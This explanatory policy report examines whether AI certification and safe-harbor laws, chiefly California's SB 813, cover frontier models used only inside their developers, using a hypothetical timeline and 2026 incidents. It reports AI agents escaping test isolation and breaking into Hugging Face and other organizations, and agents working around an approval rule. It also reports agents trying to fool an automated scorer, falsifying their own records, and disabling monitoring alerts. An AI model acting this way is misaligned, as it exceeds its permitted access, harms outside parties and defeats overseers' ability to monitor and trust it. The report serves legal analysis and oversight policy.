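# Do AI certification and safe-harbor laws cover frontier models used only inside their developer?

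## What internal use is and how a statute can cover it

Under AI certification and safe-harbor laws, a developer that lets outsiders check its safety work receives a benefit, such as certified status or protection from lawsuits. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Legislators in California, Illinois and the US Congress have proposed such laws since 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency or audit laws for the largest developers. These bills and laws mainly concern frontier models, which the state laws generally define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

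Whether an AI certification or safe-harbor law covers a given model can depend on who uses it. Internal use is the use of a model by its developer's own staff, software systems and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). It begins before any customer uses the model, and some models never reach a customer. Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. In a statute, "deploy" can mean either internal use or release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Whether a particular law covers internal use therefore depends on its definitions.

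### A model's life inside its developer

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. One model can have many checkpoints, with different behavior and safeguards. In the April 2026 safety document for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described taking "snapshots" throughout training and keeping a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Most of the test results in the document come from the final snapshot, but staff had been working with earlier ones.

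The timeline for that model is unusually well documented. Early signs in training suggested very strong capabilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Internal use began on February 24. About six weeks later, Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners for cyber defense, after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help.

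Staff mostly use such a model for ordinary work, but with unusual privileges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later and more capable model, published in June, drew on a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of the nine, an employee wanted a code change merged. Code written by an agent needed two approvals, so the model tried to relabel the code as the employee's own, which would have required only one, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic then released the same weights in two configurations, Fable 5 for the general public with extra safeguards and Mythos 5 for vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

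Other models are used only inside their developer. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had two successors to Mythos 5, and that its researchers heavily used the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic had no current plan to release Model 2, according to 吕's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026). Model 2 also generated data, and it solved 62.8% of 449 real research and development problems from inside the company, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

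The boundary of "internal" use is less clear than these examples suggest. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that earlier literature counted a model as internally deployed only if the developing organization alone could use it. Under that definition, a model stops being internally deployed on the day of its release, even if it continues to write the code that trains its successor. They instead count a model as internally deployed if it does work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, whether or not customers can also buy it. It is also unclear whether contractors count as internal users. 吕 reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off Anthropic's filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors between May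 2025 and April 2026. A later review found no evidence of misuse, but statutes could well classify those contractors differently depending on whether they refer to "employees" or "third parties".

### How far ahead, and for how long

The lag between internal use and release is not new. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that it was holding back for months, which had performed at gold-medal level on the leading mathematics olympiad. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal and best public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on the company's own capability index. That is a large gap, since Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points on the same index. But the estimate is rough, because it rests on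 one person's reading of a published chart.

The chart came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a figure for OpenAI's research organization, which by mid-August was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It also quotes the head of the company's Codex coding product, who called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available.

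A faster pace widens the gap even if the delay stays the same, because more progress happens during each month of delay. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the delay to grow as well. Releasing a model takes filters, user interfaces, agreements with cloud partners and legal review, and a developer that only wants to build the next model can skip much of that. This is an argument from incentives, and Fable 5 is some evidence against it, since Anthropic found a way to sell what was then its strongest model. Still, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If a developer did this, a law triggered by release would no longer cover its strongest models.

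A model can be dangerous even if it is used only inside its developer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that tests just before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves in training or in internal use. Safeguards may even be weaker for internal use. Interviewed for Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases developers had not put internal safeguards in place.

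### A worked timeline

The hypothetical model below makes the statutes easier to compare. Its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its training had passed 10^26 operations before the developer saved the first version listed. The months belong to no particular year, so each text is treated as in force throughout.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Staff and agents start to use Checkpoint A for coding and research |
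| April | An agent running on Checkpoint A damages an outside company's systems |
| June | The developer and an outside assessor test Checkpoint B, a later version of the same model |
| July | The developer releases Checkpoint B |
| August | Staff and agents start to use Variant C, which the developer trained further from B and never releases |
| October | An agent running on Variant C causes a second harm outside the developer |

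Every step in the sequence is plausible. Mythos Preview spent its first weeks much as Checkpoint A does, Model 2 resembles Variant C, and in 2026 AI agents caused harm outside their developers during tests.

### Negligence and the ways to limit it

The company that suffers the April damage can sue without any AI statute. Its most likely claim is negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness. It must prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the developer failed to take that care, that the failure caused the damage, and that courts award money for that kind of damage. Courts often don't award money for purely financial loss, so it helps the plaintiff that the agent damaged the company's systems. The developer can in principle be liable even though it had sold nothing. In practice the plaintiff is at a disadvantage, because the developer holds the logs, test results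 and permission settings, and an outsider may not know that Checkpoint A exists.

A legislature that wants to reward safety work can reduce this exposure in several ways. Immunity bars the claim once the developer meets the conditions, however careless it was. An affirmative defense lets the claim proceed but defeats it if the developer proves certain facts, such as that it held a certificate and kept to its terms. The two overlap, since a defendant usually has to prove the conditions of an immunity too, though a court may be able to decide immunity earlier and spare the developer a trial. A rebuttable presumption is weaker. It requires the court to conclude, for example, that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff brings evidence to the contrary. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of care may change little unless the statute also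 demands stronger proof than usual.

Under a certification law, a certifier judges the developer's practices against a written standard before any damage occurs, instead of a jury judging the developer's care afterward. The certifier can withdraw its approval if the practices slip. A certificate covers a particular thing as of a particular date, and for internal use those details can decide the case. If the certifier approves Checkpoint B in June, the developer will struggle to invoke that certificate for what Checkpoint A did in April. If the developer has trained B further by October, the certificate helps only if it extends to the new model. A certificate for the company as a whole might cover all three models.

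### Four questions for every text

1. Which models does the text define as covered? Size is the usual test. California's SB 53 counts the computing used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain, so under a rule like that Variant C is over the threshold if B is. That leaves open whether C is a new model or a version of an old one. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that avoids the problem. Coverage would attach to a whole family of checkpoints as soon as any of them was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period, and the developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wanted to use.

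2. Which event triggers a duty or a benefit? If it is release, nothing happens before July and nothing ever happens for Variant C. The consequences then run in opposite directions. A law that imposes duties on release frees the developer from them for A and C, while a law that grants protection on release leaves the developer fully exposed in negligence for A and C, which suits the injured companies. Internal use can serve as the trigger instead, but its start is harder to date. Charnock and colleagues observe that internal systems change continuously through further training and redeployment, with no natural moment for a report, and suggest one after every significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A trigger can also depend on the task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may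 use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one, according to Patel.

3. Which harms does the protection cover? Several of the texts concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. One company's damaged systems will normally fall far short of that. A law can therefore require the developer to assess the risks of Variant C and still have no bearing on the October lawsuit. The identity of the victim matters too, because a protection that covers only claims by users would not touch a claim by a stranger whose systems an agent damaged.

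4. What may an overseer examine? An access right is a legal power to examine a model or its records without the developer's case-by-case consent. Outside testers have mostly worked without one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testing that rests on companies volunteering access, so that testers, in one interviewee's words, "have to stay on their good side." Even METR's study of Anthropic, which METR called a high-access assessment, had limits of this kind. The team saw performance data on unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees but, as Lorica notes, had no unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that much. An overseer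 with power to examine only released models would see Checkpoint B, the one version in the timeline that harmed nobody.

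## AI agents that caused harm outside their developer during tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The harm was much like the hypothetical April event in the worked timeline. OpenAI admitted its role on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, and it later found a fourth incident. Most of what is known about these events comes from the two developers.

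### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran several models with fewer safeguards than its products have to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the intrusion came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of comparable size, played a smaller part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently been released by then, since OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that the incident involved no model planned for upcoming release.

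The tests began around July 8. The agents were supposed to work in isolation without internet access, but they got around both limits. On July 9 one of them took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From July 11 to 13 the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without saying whose agents they were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until July 20, a day after an internal alert.

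Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI also found that its models had entered four accounts on four other services. The financial loss is unclear. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a demand for $100 million, not a measured loss. Even that sum is a tenth of the damage SB 53 and the RAISE Act would count as catastrophic.

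OpenAI's own account contains material that a plaintiff could use in a negligence case. One internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A certifier that examined only the product, with those protections in place, would have learned little about the danger of the test.

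### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases. The fourth turned up in August, in test records that the original search had missed. An outside firm, Irregular, built all the tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. All four incidents happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release, although one of the models was not intended for general release, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted.

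| Model | Release | Who was affected | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (January) | A later version reached the public | Outside organizations | Unauthorized access |
| Opus 4.7 | Reached the public | A company that shared its name with the test's fictional target | Loss of credentials, bulk download of user data, deletion of records |
| Mythos 5 | Reached vetted partners in June | 15 systems that ran malicious software, one of them a security company's | Loss of the security company's credentials, access to its database |
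| Internal research model | Not intended for general release | A company with an exposed application | Unauthorized access, until the model stopped |

Anthropic notified the first three organizations on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing it had a claim. Anthropic has not named the organizations.

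In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward treating the real internet as a simulation. When it recreated the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The internal research model had originally stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

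In court, a misconfigured test environment might mean that Irregular shares the liability, while a reckless model would suggest that Anthropic is liable. A reckless model is also the harder explanation for certification to address, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A certifier relying on the same checks would probably have missed it too.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A law limited to use by the developer's own staff and systems would not cover this case, because an outside body was running the model.

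### What METR could examine at OpenAI

The Decoder reported that METR publicly called for independent investigations after the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would conduct one. Participation was voluntary for both. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out in the data.

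The team received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for test solutions, but METR concluded that they likely mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

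METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits because AI agents did much of the analysis, as many of the records were too long for people to read. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It warned that its AI analysts were less reliable than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. An article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page connects the credits to the debate over SB 813. The cost matters for any law that relies on outside assessors, because few nonprofits could pay it themselves, and an assessor that accepts credits depends on the company it is assessing.

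METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR had to rely on records of what the model had already done. About 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of those records, apparently as experiments, and METR could not rule out further, undetected falsification.

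OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warning signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR agreed not to assess the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also did not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A court deciding whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care would want answers to several of those questions.

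OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it noted otherwise. But it admitted that it made some drafting decisions partly out of worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. An assessor with a right to access would have less reason to worry. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader, though it still depends on Anthropic's consent. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the incident periods, and allows employees to share confidential information.

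### Protection tied to release or to the model

The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on what triggers a law's protection. If a law protected developers from negligence claims over any model they had released, OpenAI could claim protection for what GPT-5.6 Sol did, but not for what the unreleased research model did. Hugging Face would have to use records held by OpenAI to work out which agents had caused which damage. This would also be odd policy, because protection would depend on a commercial decision unrelated to how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

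A protection tied to the model itself could cover both models, whether or not OpenAI ever released them, if a certifier had approved them. OpenAI would have had little commercial reason to seek approval for a research prototype, but the protection might have given it a reason. The best argument for extending such protection to internal use is that the developer would have to let someone inspect the model before it could benefit. But the extension could also take away a claim that the victims would otherwise have.

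As with Checkpoints A and B in the worked timeline, the date and scope of a certificate matter. If certification at release protected everything a model had ever done, Anthropic could in principle cite a certificate for the finished Opus 4.6 to defend against a claim over what an early checkpoint did in January. Both companies had switched off or left out safeguards that customers would have had, so a certificate for the product would not necessarily cover the test.

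A law might also cover models that staff use for work but not models that a developer is only training or testing. One of METR's agreed questions was whether the models had been "internally deployed, or used only for testing". The difference doesn't matter to the victim, and the risk isn't confined to tests. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal deployment had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

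### Who can sue, and who has

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and in principle so could the customers whose datasets the agents accessed, if they can show a loss that the law compensates. The organizations in Anthropic's incidents are in a similar position. Hugging Face might also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer. Most of the other victims had no evident connection with the developer.

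In the first reported lawsuit, the nonprofit advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco, in a complaint dated September 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on two California laws. One prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. The other, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The group wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

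The group will find it hard to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly." The 2026 statute removes the defense of blaming the AI, but the group must still show what OpenAI knew. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The observations in May partly support that allegation. They show that some staff knew of agents reaching the internet, but not that anyone knew of an attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Negligence would be easier to prove here because it requires carelessness rather than knowledge. The statute also leaves room for a certification defense, which would rest on the developer's safety work rather than the agents' autonomy.

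California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents and had disclosed 27 of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. The company replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

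Attorney General Bonta is asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Eighty violations by each of the two defendants would bring only $400,000 in penalties, so the order may matter much more. A safe harbor that covered only private negligence claims would not block this suit. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI before suing but, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If so, the state saw less than METR was shown by invitation.

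## California's SB 813 as proposed in 2025: certification as a defense in court

More than a year before anyone sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, California's legislature considered a bill that would have let a developer use certification as a defense in such a suit. SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records. On March 26, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private AI certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. The version that became law in September 2026 omits the defense.

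The scheme draws on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, an undated podcast interview, she describes "regulatory markets", in which a government decides how much risk is acceptable and licensed private bodies compete to work out what companies must do to stay within that limit. Her original proposal would have required companies to hire one of these bodies. Too few existed to impose that requirement, so SB 813 made certification voluntary and offered legal protection to attract developers.

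### How a model would have gained protection

Under the March text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), an organization that wanted to become an MRO had to send the state's Attorney General a plan. The Attorney General decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", considering the applicant's staff, the rigor of its methods and its independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it, and had to designate at least one MRO. A designation lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it sooner on several grounds, for example if the MRO systematically departed from its plan or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

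The bill contained no technical safety standards, so the standards for certification depended almost entirely on the plan. The plan had to describe how the MRO would check that a developer exercised "heightened care" and followed "predeployment and postdeployment best practices". It had to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and model autonomy and exfiltration (the escape or theft of a model's weights). It also had to specify how developers would disclose risks and incidents to the MRO, what a certificate applied to, how long it lasted, and which model updates required a new one.

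The MRO would audit developers that sought certification, issue certificates, and withdraw them from models that no longer met its requirements. A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage would have an affirmative defense if it could prove that an MRO had certified the model in question and that the certificate was in force "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". The only exception would be for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised clients to include certification in their legal defense planning.

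The defense applied to AI models of any size, with no 10^26-operation threshold, and to harm of any size, so a certificate would have worked the same way after a catastrophe as after a car crash. It also protected every defendant, including a customer who had misused the model carelessly. But it covered only injury and property damage. Hugging Face might have had trouble showing that the copying of private datasets was "property damage", and OpenAI could not have used the defense against a claim for any copying that didn't qualify. The defense also would not have stopped a suit by the state for civil penalties.

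### From a defense to a presumption

McNerney agreed to weaken the defense at the bill's first policy committee. A staff analysis for the April 29 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), had described it as "near total immunity". Under the May 1 text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have had to presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care if an MRO had certified the model at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

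This was a much smaller benefit, since anyone with a serious case would have some evidence of carelessness. Under California's rules of evidence, some presumptions end once contrary evidence comes in, and the May wording reads like one of those. The jury would then have weighed the certificate along with the other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the March bill, had told the committee that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and the amended bill gave developers little beyond that.

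The presumption from certification might still have mattered for internal use, where the developer holds most of the evidence. A company that knew only that an agent had entered its systems would have needed to obtain the developer's records through the court before it could rebut that presumption.

Two other changes in May narrowed the bill in ways that matter for unreleased models. The presumption protected only "a developer", whereas the earlier defense had protected any defendant. MROs would also now certify particular models and applications. The March text was inconsistent on this point, because MROs were to certify developers' "exercise of heightened care" but the defense depended on the certification of a model. A developer could have argued that a certificate for its practices covered everything it built, including models that only its staff used. The May text made that argument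 much harder.

### Whether a model used only by staff was "deployed"

Both versions defined a developer as someone who develops a model or application that is "deployed in the state", but neither defined "deployed". Under the March text this mattered only indirectly, because the defense attached to a certified model and did not mention developers, and the definition of a model did not require deployment. An opponent could still argue that MROs existed to check on "developers", and that a company with an undeployed model was not one, at least for that model. Under the May text only a developer could invoke the presumption, so protection depended partly on what "deployed" meant.

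There are good reasons to read "deployed" as including internal use. In ordinary English, a company deploys software when it puts the software to use, whoever the users are. Every plan also had to address risks that included autonomy and exfiltration, both of which a developer faces before release. Exfiltration is mainly a danger while the weights are still inside the company. A January 2026 amendment defined a "deployer" to include anyone who "makes operational" a model within the state. That fits this reading, although a court could equally treat the new wording as a change of meaning.

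A developer could also argue that it qualifies as a developer even without the broad reading. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have released many models in California, so each literally meets the definition, which does not expressly require that the model in the lawsuit be one the company deployed. This argument is probably weak. The May text protected a developer "of" the model that caused the harm, and it would be strange if releasing an old chatbot brought an unrelated research model within the law.

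The best argument for the narrow reading is the phrase "predeployment and postdeployment". It assumes that deployment is a single event, and AI companies usually use the word to mean release. If internal use counted, deployment in the worked timeline would have occurred in February, and the tests before the July release would be postdeployment tests. The bill's findings also support the narrow reading, since they concern consumer protection, public trust and the "market advantage" of certification. The Judiciary Committee's examples were a fleet of self-driving vehicles and a companion chatbot. Its analysis also noted that the law disfavors immunity, which might lead a court to choose the meaning that takes away fewer claims.

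The March text covered internal models more easily than the May text did. Even under the broad reading, use had to occur "in the state". Use by staff in San Francisco would qualify, but it is less clear whether it would if a team outside California ran agents in a Texas data center.

### One certificate and many checkpoints

A certificate protected the model "in question", but the bill left unclear whether a later checkpoint was still the same model. It defined a model as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. Every checkpoint fits that definition, which suggests that each is a separate model needing its own certificate. But each plan also had to set "technical thresholds" for updates that would end a certificate's protection. This implies that other updates would leave the certificate in force, so a later checkpoint could count as the same model.

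The MRO would have decided when a model needed a new certificate. It might have required one after any further training, or only after a given amount of computing or a given rise in test scores. A strict rule might have meant new certificates every few weeks, while a loose one would have let a single certificate cover a series of models that nobody outside the developer had examined. Developers could have chosen their MRO, and they would have had an obvious reason to prefer one with loose rules. Under the March text, the Attorney General could have responded only by rejecting the MRO's whole plan or revoking its designation. The May text required the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for plans, which could have included rules for internal checkpoints.

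The provision on updates applied only to later versions of a model. Nothing in the bill extended a certificate to earlier checkpoints or to versions with the safeguards removed, neither of which would normally be called an update. Both limits would have mattered in the 2026 incidents, which involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and test models with reduced safeguards. The bill also distinguished models from applications, meaning software that uses a model to perform tasks. A certificate for a chat product might therefore not have covered the same weights running as an agent with access to a company's servers.

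The developer would have needed records showing which checkpoint caused the damage and that the certificate covered it. The March defense required the developer to prove the certificate, and a party that relies on a presumption must normally prove the fact that triggers it. A developer that could show only that some version of the model was certified should have lost the protection.

### The April and October harms

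To apply the bill to the worked timeline, suppose that the outside assessor in June is an MRO and certifies Checkpoint B that month, and that the damage to each victim's systems counts as property damage.

In the April case, nobody had certified anything when Checkpoint A caused the damage, so the developer would have faced an ordinary negligence claim under either text. The developer could have avoided this by having A certified before staff began using it in February. The bill did not require that, but would have allowed it, at least if internal use counted as deployment.

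The defense depended on the date of the injury, not the date of the careless act, so a small change in the facts could alter the result. Suppose the agent had planted faulty code in April that destroyed the victim's files in August, when B had a certificate. The developer would still have needed to show that A and B were the same model, which the forward-looking rule on updates makes difficult. If only one checkpoint were involved, however, a developer could have trained it carelessly, obtained a certificate, and had a complete defense under the March text when the carelessness caused harm a month later.

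The October case depends on whether Variant C, which the developer made by training B further, was still the model that the MRO had certified. If the further training stayed below the threshold in the MRO's plan, C shared B's certificate. It would probably also have counted as deployed, because the developer had released that same model in July. If the training exceeded the threshold, C was a new, uncertified model and the developer had no protection. The meaning of "deployed" would decide the case only if the developer had obtained a separate certificate for C.

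| Harm | March 2025 text | May 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| April, Checkpoint A | No defense | No presumption |
| October, Variant C within B's certificate | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | Presumption of reasonable care, probably |
| October, Variant C outside B's certificate | No defense | No presumption |
| October, Variant C with its own certificate | Complete defense, if the MRO could certify an unreleased model | Presumption only if C counts as deployed |

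The second row is the most worrying for a victim. No outsider had tested the weights that the October agent ran on, yet the company it harmed might have lost its claim because of a technical threshold in a document that an MRO wrote and the Attorney General could not edit.

### What an MRO could have examined

Neither text gave MROs the legal power to enter a developer's premises, run its models or demand its records. An MRO's plan had to include "an approach to ensuring disclosure" of risks, incidents and safety measures, but the plan bound only the MRO. A developer's duty to disclose would have come from its agreement with the MRO, and the developer could avoid that duty by not seeking a certificate. The bill also let either the MRO or the developer hire the security vendor that tested the developer's model.

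Hadfield thinks contracts are a better way to get information from companies than government demands. She argues that companies share more with a private body that is bound to protect their secrets, and that an MRO can refuse to certify a company that withholds information it needs. This is plausible for Checkpoint B because the developer wants to sell it. An MRO with a demanding plan could have required a full account of earlier incidents before certifying B, and so learned in June about the damage in April. It could also have insisted on seeing every model that staff used. But a rival MRO could have asked for less, and the developer might not have wanted a certificate at all for a model like Variant C.

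The state would have seen even less. The bill required MROs to send the Attorney General and the legislature an annual report with "aggregated" information on capabilities and results, but the report didn't have to mention any particular checkpoint. MROs also had to keep their documents for ten years, which might have helped a later investigation. Each plan had to include whistleblower protections at certified developers, so an employee might have reported a dangerous internal model that the company had not disclosed. Hadfield accepts that a government working through private regulators may not examine all of the labs' information itself. She also argues that the law keeps what happens inside a corporation private unless the company or the government decides otherwise. SB 813 would have changed that only for developers that agreed.

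### The dispute over the shield

The Judiciary Committee's analysis supported independent evaluation but objected to granting immunity in exchange. It argued that liability gives companies a financial reason to keep looking for dangers, and that a certified company would have little reason to do more than its certificate required. The company might even avoid looking, since knowledge of a danger could help prove intent. In the committee's example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and the bill's only stated penalty was that the MRO might lose its designation.

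This objection is in one way stronger for internal use. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, but an internal model has none, so liability to third parties is one of the few outside pressures on its developer. The March text would have removed much of that pressure. But the committee also suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough for certification, and that trust is worth little for a model with no buyers. Some legal benefit may therefore be necessary if certification of internal models is to remain voluntary.

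The committee was also skeptical of the certifiers. Any organization could apply to become an MRO, and each MRO would audit its own independence. MROs would also compete for clients and might lower their standards to win them. Opponents doubted that the Attorney General's office had the money or technical skill to supervise them. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. Fathom states on its *Open Letter* page that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. This addresses concerns about its donors, but not about certification fees, which Hadfield expects companies to pay.

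Fathom's cofounder Andrew Freedman answered many of these criticisms in the podcast, after the May amendment. He thought "liability shield" was probably too strong a term for a presumption that a plaintiff could rebut, and he argued that the aim should be fewer injuries, not more successful lawsuits. Hadfield added that litigation comes late, is expensive and is not open to everyone. Both points are fair, but they defend the amended bill. Hadfield's claim that courts would keep their role is true of the presumption but largely untrue of the defense that the committee had criticized.

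Hadfield addressed the race to the bottom by discussing credit rating agencies, whose generous ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. She said they failed because the government created demand for their ratings, shielded them from liability and did not check how well they did their job. MROs would have a government supervisor that could revoke their licenses. Freedman also wanted the state to examine MROs' finances and make sure that an MRO could survive refusing certificates to most of the leading labs. This is a serious answer to the committee, but it describes a stronger bill than the one the committee was considering. Freedman said that a commission with relevant expertise should probably supervise the MROs, and that he would like an amendment to exclude extremely large harms.

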